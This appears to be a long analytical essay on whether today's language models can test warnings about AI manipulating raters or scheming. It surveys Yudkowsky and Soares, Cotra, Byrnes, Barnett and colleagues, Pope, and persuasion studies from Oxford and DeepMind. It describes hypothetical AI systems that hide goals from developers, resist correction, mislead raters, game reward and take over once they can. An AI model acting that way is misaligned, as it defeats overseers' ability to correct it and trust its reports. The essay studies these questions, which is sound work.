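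Taken alone, the dialogue's argument would also undermine trust in honest people. A con artist who planned to rob a friend after thirty years would act like a good friend until then. If one fund manager in a hundred is a fraudster, and honest and fraudulent managers alike pay their early investors, the chance that a manager who has paid is a fraudster is still 1%. Yudkowsky accepts that the starting probability has to come from somewhere else. He writes that people judging Bankman must consider "which sort of creatures end up more common" in the real world.

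People can check a suspected financial fraud against a long history of similar schemes, but there is no comparable history of AI systems strong enough to scheme. Anyone defending the warnings therefore needs independent grounds for thinking that schemers would be common among those systems, such as Cotra's argument that training on approval rewards manipulation. The Ponzi analogy gives readers who doubt that argument no other reason to expect schemers.

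The two theories about Bankman predict the same record only if the record shows nothing but payments. An auditor with his bank statements could soon tell the theories apart. Similarly, researchers may find differences between honest and scheming models that ordinary conversations don't reveal, by inspecting the models' internals or putting them in situations their developers did not anticipate.

### Testing a dictator on a small town

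Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares consider another problem more fundamental. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the periods before and after some AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the earlier period, but they need those methods to work in the later one.

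The comparison is with making a co-worker named Bob the dictator of a country. People could first try him out as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, and abusing a mock office is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Bob may sincerely expect to rule well because he has never had real power. He need not be hiding anything, as an AI planning a treacherous turn would be.

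Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into thinking it could seize power, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that falls for fake weapons is different from one that has built real ones and understands them in detail. Researchers could instead study the AI's internal states to predict how it would react to a real opportunity, but the prediction would rely on an untested theory of how its mind would change as it grew more capable, or of how its smarter successors would differ from it.

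Even very successful theories can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted accurately in a vast range of cases, but engineers who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would fail. One of the few early signs of the theory's limits was an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Le Verrier had attributed to an unseen planet.

Yudkowsky takes further examples from space flight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced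 those eleven months. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another update.

The Viking case most closely resembles the worry about manipulation. Developers correct a model by judging its outputs, so a model that distorts their judgement becomes harder to correct. The loss of independent audits that Kumar and Garrabrant describe is therefore a good reason to discount tests that depend on human judgement when forecasting what a superhuman manipulator would do.

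The gap between the two periods is much less of an obstacle to testing the incentive claim, that training on approval rewards manipulation. A model can mislead a rater about a piece of code without being able to resist correction, and developers can recover from the mistake. Researchers can therefore study this claim repeatedly in the earlier period.

Yudkowsky denies ever having said that engineers learn nothing from prototypes, which is what the argument would imply if taken to an extreme. He credits NASA's knowledge with bringing Mars Observer close to success. The dispute is therefore about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones. Suppose today's models pass some test, and an observer would put the risk from later models at 5% if she knew the result carried over and at 60% if she knew it didn't. She should put the risk at 32.5% if she thinks the result has a 50% chance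 of carrying over, and at 54.5% if she thinks the chance is only 10%.

Sam Marks, a researcher who had earlier criticised Yudkowsky's framing, argued in the discussion of the essay *Irretrievability* that the value of working with weaker systems depends on how similar they are to stronger ones, how much time people have with them and how well they use that time. He found nothing in the essay to change his estimate of that value. Some skeptics also doubt that there is a sharp line between the periods of weaker and stronger systems, since capability rises gradually.

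Others expect much of current models' good behaviour to carry over to more powerful systems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that ordinary training could teach AI systems to follow instructions even when their options go from few to almost unlimited. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats existing systems' success with unfamiliar inputs as somewhat reassuring, even if strange drives produce it. Neither paper measures how far good behaviour would carry over to a system that could defeat its makers, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no such measurement to support their pessimism.

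### Predicting the end without the middle

Skeptics often ask why people who are so confident about superintelligence make so few predictions about the next few years. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the examples from their book: you will almost certainly lose the lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up, and an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

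Yudkowsky and Soares call such predictions easy calls. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes them as predictions about the state a system will settle into whatever path it takes. He notes that the book contains no prediction of when or how someone will build a superintelligence. In *Resources for Part II*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". An advocate can therefore predict, without contradiction, that superhuman AI will manipulate people while having no opinion about whether next year's chatbot will mislead its raters.

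But lotteries and ice cubes are easy to predict because the rules of a lottery let anyone calculate the odds, and everyone has seen ice melt. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence ends up doing, so an advocate needs a theory of why so many paths would end in manipulation. Such a theory usually has implications for the path as well. For example, someone who understands melting can't follow a single molecule, but she can predict that in a minute the ice cube will be smaller and the water cooler.

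Some processes end predictably without warning signs. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has less than one chance in a billion billion of lasting an hour, yet nothing about it changes until it decays. Physicists can be confident about this because they have counted the decays of many similar atoms. People who expect manipulation to appear just as suddenly have no earlier superintelligences to study. Without a well-supported theory, someone could use the same reasoning to predict the opposite, that AI will end up benevolent however badly it behaves along the way.

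A review in Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as predicting in their book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Evidence about what current techniques produce must then have some bearing on the forecast, even if it comes from systems far from superintelligent.

### Chatbots trained to sound friendly

Companies train their chatbots to be pleasant, so a chatbot's pleasantness is a poor guide to anything else about it. Near the end of the Ponzi dialogue, Yudkowsky has a listener sketch a deliberately oversimplified history of AI in five stages. At first, models are not smart enough to consider wiping out humanity, and there is probably little beneath their friendly surface to contradict it. Slightly later models, such as Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, talk openly about foolish plans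 to do so. Companies then use RLHF to stop such talk, and after that nobody can trust what models say as a sign of what they would otherwise be thinking.

Models in the third stage have more coherent goals, but developers may still be able to train particular goals out of them. By the fourth stage, models know what their developers want to see and show it to them, so training can no longer remove the hidden goals. In the last stage, they calculate that they would win, and they act. The listener compares the early models to Bernie Bankman at age five. If he promised never to steal because his parents would hit him for any other answer, his promise would be little evidence of his honesty as an adult, even though he was too young to be plotting anything.

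Suppose that, without training in manners, a model with good motives would be polite in 99% of its answers and a model with bad motives in 66%. A polite answer would then be 1.5 times as likely to come from the model with good motives as from the other. If a company trains both models until they are polite 99% of the time, a polite answer is equally likely from either and is no longer evidence about motives.

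This is a sound reason to ignore a chatbot's tone, and its assurances about itself, when judging its motives. It is a weaker reason to ignore behaviour that the company did not train directly, such as what a model does during a long task that nobody expected to reveal anything. Training can also change a model's motives, not just its manners. Parents who punish stealing sometimes raise honest adults, and Yudkowsky's third stage allows for something similar.

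Hostile talk is weak evidence of motives too. A model that has learned to imitate science fiction can threaten people without any lasting wish to harm them. Yudkowsky himself holds that the talk of wiping out humanity in the second stage does not reflect a deep drive to do it. An advocate who dismisses friendly chatbots as evidence therefore can't treat Sydney's hostility as strong evidence.

Rater manipulation, moreover, does not require a motive, so researchers can look for it without first settling what lies behind a model's manners.

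### A different kind of system

The reasons so far assume that today's language models are early versions of the dangerous systems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models are more likely a different kind of system. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says he works on "brain-like" AI, meaning a system that learns a model of the world, plans with it, and learns from reward which results to pursue. He considers such a system as different from a language model as a frogfish is from a human.

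Byrnes considers an AI capable enough to do things like run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so the AI needs a way to find the rare actions that do. He sees only two ways that work in practice. The AI can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism, or it can copy what skilled humans would do.

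An AI that searches for results will use any means available unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how. He warns that if such a system is taught that lying is bad, it will in effect learn that getting caught lying is bad. But language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, and most people are not ruthless. He therefore expects language models to behave fairly well, and sees their behaviour as "no evidence either way" about the systems he fears. He does appeal to other real systems, saying that people who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant found the agents ruthless by default when they worked at all.

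Byrnes also considers whether language models could become superintelligent. If they continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build superintelligence in another way. If developers modify them to get further, he thinks they will have to add consequentialism, which will bring ruthlessness with it. In a reply to a reader, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, the models would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He argues that errors would accumulate unless results guided those decisions, and that the influence of the original human text would gradually fade.

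The reader objected that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The reader also suggested that a planner built on top of human imitation might keep human-like goals. Humans pursue results too, but their social instincts usually stop them from doing so ruthlessly.

Byrnes's theory implies that language models should grow more ruthless as more of their ability comes from reward. If reinforcement learning is becoming more important in these models, that part of the theory can be tested on them. Byrnes would have to say in advance how to measure how much of a model's ability comes from reward. Otherwise, he could explain away any well-behaved model by calling it an imitator.

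Not every advocate of the warnings can use Byrnes's argument. Cotra expected existing training techniques to be enough to build Alex, so her warning is about models developed from today's. Kumar and Garrabrant saw human text as a source of danger because it teaches a system about people, whereas Byrnes sees it as the main reason that language models behave decently.

### What advocates would have to give up

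An advocate who fully accepts all five arguments believes that today's models would look much the same whether the warnings were right or wrong. She can then dismiss a skeptic who points to well-behaved models, but she must also stop citing badly behaved ones, including those on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Her confidence in the warnings would have to rest on theory and on evidence from outside language models, such as the reinforcement-learning agents Byrnes mentions.

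She can keep some of that evidence by making the weaker claim that current models are a poor test of the warnings rather than no test at all. Suppose she thinks a model of today's strength has a 5% chance of visibly manipulating its raters if the warnings are right, and a 1% chance if they are wrong. Catching a model doing so would multiply the odds that the warnings are right by five, while each well-behaved model would reduce those odds by only about 4%. Fifty well-behaved models would together cut the odds to about an eighth of their starting value if each were an independent test. Models from a few companies with similar training are far from independent, so the true reduction would be smaller.

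## The case that current models already count against the warnings

Some skeptics think that today's language models are a fair test of the warnings and that the results so far count against them. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, give the fullest statement of this view. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check their arguments without trusting them. They were writing about Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so some of their arguments apply differently to the claim that models will learn to manipulate their raters.

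### What a theory of training should predict

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training methods like today's will give AI systems preferences that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues ask them for a prediction about existing systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Developers already use these methods, so a theory of what the methods produce should yield predictions about current models. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, Barnett and colleagues call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

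Barnett and colleagues also think that experience so far counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people talk to AI models every day, often about situations that never came up in training, and companies keep giving the models new tools. Barnett and colleagues consider the theory's most natural prediction to be that models would plot to kill everyone, yet when they wrote in November 2025, people had rarely if ever caught a model doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many different goals could make a model act nicely. Barnett and colleagues reply that many different goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might want to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

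People eat the cookies because they know that hardly anyone poisons an office. As in the Ponzi scheme example, people have no comparable experience with AI systems strong enough to scheme.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replied to that essay line by line. S.K. argued that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity now. Models may also recognise when people are testing them. If S.K. is right, the absence of murder plots is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

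But a model can benefit from fooling a rater without surviving on its own, because it gets the higher rating immediately. Advocates therefore can't use S.K.'s first reply to explain away a lack of rater manipulation. Barnett and colleagues can reasonably demand a prediction about existing systems here, and Cotra's argument implies one. If training on approval rewards manipulation, models trained on human ratings should show a wider gap between approval and correctness than similar models trained only on answers known to be correct.

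### Whether you get what you train for

Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people today enjoy ice cream and use contraception. He infers that developers will also end up with systems whose goals differ from what the training rewarded.

Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a neural network directly. They think this resembles the way a brain learns from experience, which can shape values predictably. For example, people raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest tend to condemn it too.

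Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, made a related argument in 2023 after hearing Yudkowsky on a podcast. He compared the genome to the code that runs a training process, and the connections in a brain to the numbers in a trained network. By this analogy, people today are new learners with similar genes and different experiences, rather than ancient people moved to a new environment. Comparing them with ancient people therefore shows how two systems differ when they learn from different data, whereas developers want to know how one trained system will behave when its inputs change. Pope expects much less change when only the inputs differ.

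He also thought the ice cream example had a simple lesson. People come to want ice cream because eating it activates reward circuits in their brains, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He added that this might not be easy.

S.K. answers the moneylending example by pointing to extramarital sex, which people have despite growing up in cultures that condemn it. Another critic thinks that developers have less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the model, but developers don't choose the adjustments individually. They choose a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, and instructions that short would fit easily into a genome.

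Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about how precise training is, that precision is not reassuring about manipulation. A rater who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one unknowingly rewards it, so Pope's advice is hardest to follow where a model is most misleading. A very precise training process could teach a model to be honest about questions its raters can check and misleading about the rest. A cruder process might teach it to be honest about both, because always being honest is simpler than being honest only when raters can check.

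Advocates of the warnings have the opposite difficulty, because if training often fails to produce what it rewards, it may also fail to produce manipulation, even where manipulation would earn more reward. An advocate who relies on the evolution analogy therefore needs another reason to expect models to pursue approval. She might say that a model with some unrelated goal would seek approval to stop its developers from changing that goal, but this prediction assumes that the model plans.

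### Predicting people and steering them

Kumar and Garrabrant argued that little would have to go wrong for a system with a good model of humans to become a manipulator. One reader said this sounded like magical thinking, and imagined a data scientist named Taylor who works for a police department. To help detectives waste less time on crimes they will never solve, Taylor fits a simple statistical formula to past cases and uses it to predict which new ones are solvable. The reader argued that nobody would advise Taylor to stop on the grounds that the formula was too close to a machine for committing the perfect crime.

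Taylor's formula only produces a number for each case. It can't commit crimes because it has no goal and can't act, but a burglar could use it to find the kinds of burglary with the lowest numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant meant roughly this when they said that a good predictor supplies part of what a manipulator needs, and that someone could misuse it with a small change. The example also shows that the missing parts, a goal and the ability to act, matter a great deal.

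Pope thought language models lack some of those parts too. Yudkowsky had offered a wild guess that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope replied that predicting text is something these models do, not something they want. Water flows downhill, which reduces its gravitational energy, but it never digs out a lakebed to get lower. Similarly, when a prompt tells a model that it can influence which texts go into its future training data, the model's choice depends on the role the prompt gives it, and it does not simply choose the most predictable texts.

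This is a good objection to the idea that learning to predict people is enough to make a system manipulate them, but it applies less well to RLHF. If a model happens to mislead a rater and gets a high rating, training makes similar answers more likely. Nothing similar happens to water that deepens a lake. The model can learn to mislead without having that as a goal, and a good model of people gives it more ways to arrive by chance at answers that raters reward.

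### Intermediate systems and the first real opportunity

Advocates who expect a sharp gap between AI that people can safely correct and AI that could defeat them have to explain why there would be so little in between. Barnett and colleagues imagine a genetic engineering programme that makes each generation of humans smarter. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have lived with many less enhanced generations first and could have adjusted the programme when problems appeared. Microsoft is another example of intermediate power, since it would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through similar levels of power, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others.

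For manipulation, this suggests that systems will be able to fool careless raters before they can fool careful ones, and that some will get caught. Developers would then have real cases to study long before any system could fool every expert.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply by analogy that if people enslave young dragons, it hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because they will roast their captors once they are grown. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

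The reply is stronger without the dragon analogy. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could take over if it tried, and nobody will have seen how such a system behaves in that position. Suppose a bank trusts a cashier with gradually larger sums. If he steals on impulse, the bank will probably find out while the sums are small. If he is waiting for enough to retire abroad, his record will be clean until he disappears, and raising the sums more slowly will only delay the theft.

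If a bank hired a hundred cashiers who were each waiting for a chance to steal a large sum, some would steal a smaller sum or act at the wrong time, and the bank would learn that it had been hiring thieves. Similarly, if many different AI systems shared a problem, some could reveal it before any of them was strong enough to take over. Copies of one model would be less informative, because they might all wait for the same opportunity.

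The continuity argument therefore works much better against warnings about bad habits than against Bostrom's treacherous turn. Like the impulsive cashier, a model that learned from its ratings to hide weak answers behind a confident tone should show the habit even while its raters are still hard to fool.

S.K. doubts that the genetic engineering example carries over to AI. Enhanced humans would keep most human instincts, and they would have to organise, communicate and agree with one another before they could replace everyone else. S.K. expects this to be easier for advanced AI systems.

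Some abilities may also improve less gradually than others. Pope pointed out that performance on a single task often improves suddenly, as it did in the board game Go, while average performance across many tasks improves more smoothly. He concluded that Go was a poor guide to general intelligence. But the ability to mislead a rater about a particular kind of work might also improve suddenly, and a smooth overall trend would not reveal the jump. People who rely on intermediate systems for a warning should therefore measure this ability separately.

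### Fixing one version after another

Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing problems as they appeared. According to Barnett and colleagues, the same process has worked for language models. They say that OpenAI used it to make its models dramatically more controllable and better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without finding any single solution to alignment. Pope likewise found that new ways of making models more capable had usually worked well with existing ways of training them to behave, and he expected this to continue.

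This is evidence that developers can correct the faults they notice, but a model that manipulates its raters makes its faults harder to notice. Suppose a model has 100 visible faults and 10 hidden ones, and each new version removes 80% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones. After three new versions, fewer than one visible fault and about seven hidden ones would remain. The model would be much safer than before, as Barnett and colleagues say, but not as safe as it appeared.

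Repeated fixes can also select for faults that get past the testers, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned. Yudkowsky expects training methods chosen this way to fail on more intelligent systems. According to one participant, most AI safety researchers are less certain than Yudkowsky that the failure would be sudden and invisible.

Barnett and colleagues take some future risks seriously. They think the most plausible are those with direct precedents in current models, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task). Rater manipulation is closely related to both, so by their standard it is one of the more plausible risks. They object mainly to the further claim that AI will kill everyone.

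Precedent can be a poor guide to new risks. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers began replacing poisonous gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were far safer for users. Decades of use gave no sign that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Their prediction supports advocates who trust theory over a good safety record, but it relied on chemical reactions that other scientists could test in a laboratory. Barnett and colleagues argue that the case for AI doom lacks this kind of support.

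### Asking for predictions in advance

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a similar demand of Yudkowsky in 2021, during a long written conversation that covered expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent scores each action by multiplying the value it places on every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. It then picks the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky expected any AI that could solve many novel problems to work roughly like this.

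Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said it predicts that people who want money will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo replied that everyone knew this already. People have often overestimated how strongly familiar facts support an elegant theory, and he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can yet verify but be no help with things people can verify.

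Yudkowsky answered that an obvious prediction is still a prediction. His example was that evolutionary psychology implies people will enjoy sex. Without evolution, there would be no reason for animals to want sex more than they want to roll down hills, even if a critic can call the prediction common sense. He also thought that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that anyone who refused to theorise about them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo said that having so few examples made it worse that Yudkowsky's theory had predicted nothing new about either.

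Bayes' rule partly supports both of them. A likelihood ratio does not depend on when the observation was made, so an old fact can be as strong evidence as a new one. But people find it hard to judge how probable a theory made a fact once they know the fact. Suppose an advocate starts with even odds and thinks that familiar facts favour her theory by 20 to 1, which would make her 95% confident. If hindsight has inflated that ratio fourfold, the correct ratio is 5 to 1, and she should be only 83% confident.

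Yudkowsky agreed that advance predictions would justify more confidence. If his theory were as well supported as thermodynamics, he said, he would dismiss opposing views as physicists dismiss perpetual motion machines. But he objected that Ngo applied the standard selectively, since Ngo had not demanded similar predictions from people who expected AI to develop gradually. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave some credit to the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about GPT-3.

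Some of what Yudkowsky said in 2021 can now be checked. He said he would not be surprised to see online companions holding impressively humanlike conversations, and such companions now exist. He also expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial, though he soon softened this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. Neither result is much evidence about whether AI will manipulate people.

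He offered a clearer test of his main forecast. He did not think an AI could invent a way to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. An AI that did this harmlessly would prove him wrong, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether building that AI was safe.

His predictions about the period before then were less definite. During the conversation, Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was confident humanity would not pass slowly through a stage of half-capable AI. Yudkowsky replied that such a stage was "allowed". He later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using systems that could dramatically increase the world's output. Such a period would not refute him, but it would count in his critics' favour if they thought it likely and he thought it improbable.

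Pope doubted that Yudkowsky was good at judging which problems in machine learning are hard. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, had not worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they had worked within a day. Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's argument that an error in designing a first rocket is unlikely to make it fly higher than expected. He answered that Yudkowsky was more like a critic who gives reasons why the rocket will fail, so finding errors in those reasons should make success seem more likely. Pope is right about the specific reasons, but someone could still expect the rocket to fail because most first rockets do.

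### Refuted and irrefutable

Skeptics sometimes say both that current models have refuted the warnings and that nothing could refute them. Barnett and colleagues, for example, say that existing models' good behaviour conflicts with the most natural prediction of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but they also call the theory unfalsifiable. These charges can't both be true of the same claim. Current models' good behaviour can count against a claim only if their bad behaviour would have counted in its favour, and in that case people can test the claim on current models.

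Both charges can be fair if they are about different claims. One might be that AI with today's abilities will already be hard to control, and another that only far stronger AI will be. Barnett and colleagues suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims when new evidence arrives or made claims vague enough to fit anything. They note that the two did not predict how easy it would be to make today's models behave in a friendly way. But that ease could refute their claims only if they had predicted it would be hard, which is different from failing to predict it would be easy.

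An advocate can legitimately move from one claim to the other, but if she once believed both, she should become less confident overall. Suppose she considers three possibilities. Early trouble means AI becomes hard to control at about today's level, late trouble means this happens only at a much higher level, and no trouble means it never happens. The table shows how her beliefs should change if models at today's level behave well.

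| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of good behaviour at today's level | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trouble | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Late trouble | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| No trouble | 50% | 90% | 68% |

The total probability she gives to trouble falls from 50% to 32%, even though she now thinks late trouble is more likely than before. If she had only ever expected late trouble, the good behaviour would not have changed her estimate.

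An untested claim can still be true, so skeptics who call the warnings unfalsifiable have a stronger case against being confident in them than against their truth. Someone who is nearly certain that trouble will appear in later models needs strong reasons that don't come from current ones. To refute the claim that training models on human approval rewards manipulation, skeptics would need evidence about how often models mislead their raters. The absence of plots to kill everyone isn't evidence of how often that happens.

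## Whether language models are already superhuman persuaders

In typed conversations with strangers, the best language models now change people's minds more than world-class debaters do. They seem to do this mainly by supplying more information more quickly than a person can type. Such comparisons let researchers check part of a claim advocates often make, that today's models are too weak to test warnings about superhuman manipulators.

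### Debaters, canvassers and crowd workers

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as an average human, and they lost to professional debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and funded the work. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

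In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which. Afterwards they rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

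The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top 10%. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

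| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

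Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily have been chance. The table makes the coaching look less useful than it was, because its figure of 4.6 compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

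A superhuman manipulator has to be better than any human, not just the average one, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate score for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest score, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI's. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader, so they repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's, when chance alone would have produced about 16. The sample included no experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, and no friends or doctors whom the participants already trusted.

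### Three hundred words in under a second

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error under two points either way.

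The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Participants also rated the restricted AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much.

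This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write, but weaker evidence about why writing more is persuasive, because the restriction changed the messages' speed, length and number of claims at once. More claims might add up, make it likelier that one of them appeals to the reader, or give the impression of a strong case. A fast, long message may also leave people less time to think of objections. The researchers had also told every AI persuader to rely on information, because earlier work had found this the most effective strategy, so the experiments can't show how well a model would do with a strategy that nobody has thought of.

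The conditions also favoured the AI in one respect. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers might do better than the debaters did.

Overwhelming someone with facts resembles the Gish gallop, a debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. Everyone understands this method, whereas Yudkowsky warned that people should expect to lose to methods they would not understand. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, most of what happened in these conversations was persuasion, because the participants could see what their partner was arguing for and were free to disagree. Nothing in the results suggests that the AI had found an unknown weakness in human psychology.

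But the participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A model that could fluently state many falsehoods would not need to exploit hidden weaknesses in human psychology to mislead people in a short conversation. This also applies to raters, who have limited time to check long answers.

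### Small donations and fading opinions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change their opinions about policy without giving anything up. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

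Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got somewhat more people to donate, and those who did gave about 13 pence more.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their policy opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

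An effect that lasts most of a year is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, but it is small. Anyone using a model to change a country's politics would have to reach people repeatedly, and reach may matter more than persuasive skill. A chatbot that moves 1,000 people by 13 points each has less total effect than a leaflet that moves 100,000 people by one point each. Hackenburg and colleagues add that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot.

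### DeepMind's tests of manipulation

The Oxford experiments measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation in particular. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines it as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

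Participants first stated a belief or preference. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar local sum, between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them to one of three conditions. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, but no instructions to manipulate. The rest read cards with arguments for one side. Everyone then restated their view and decided whether to act on it, for example by staking a small bonus on their chosen investments.

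Akbulut and colleagues separate propensity (how often the model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). To measure propensity, they had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the model without such instructions.

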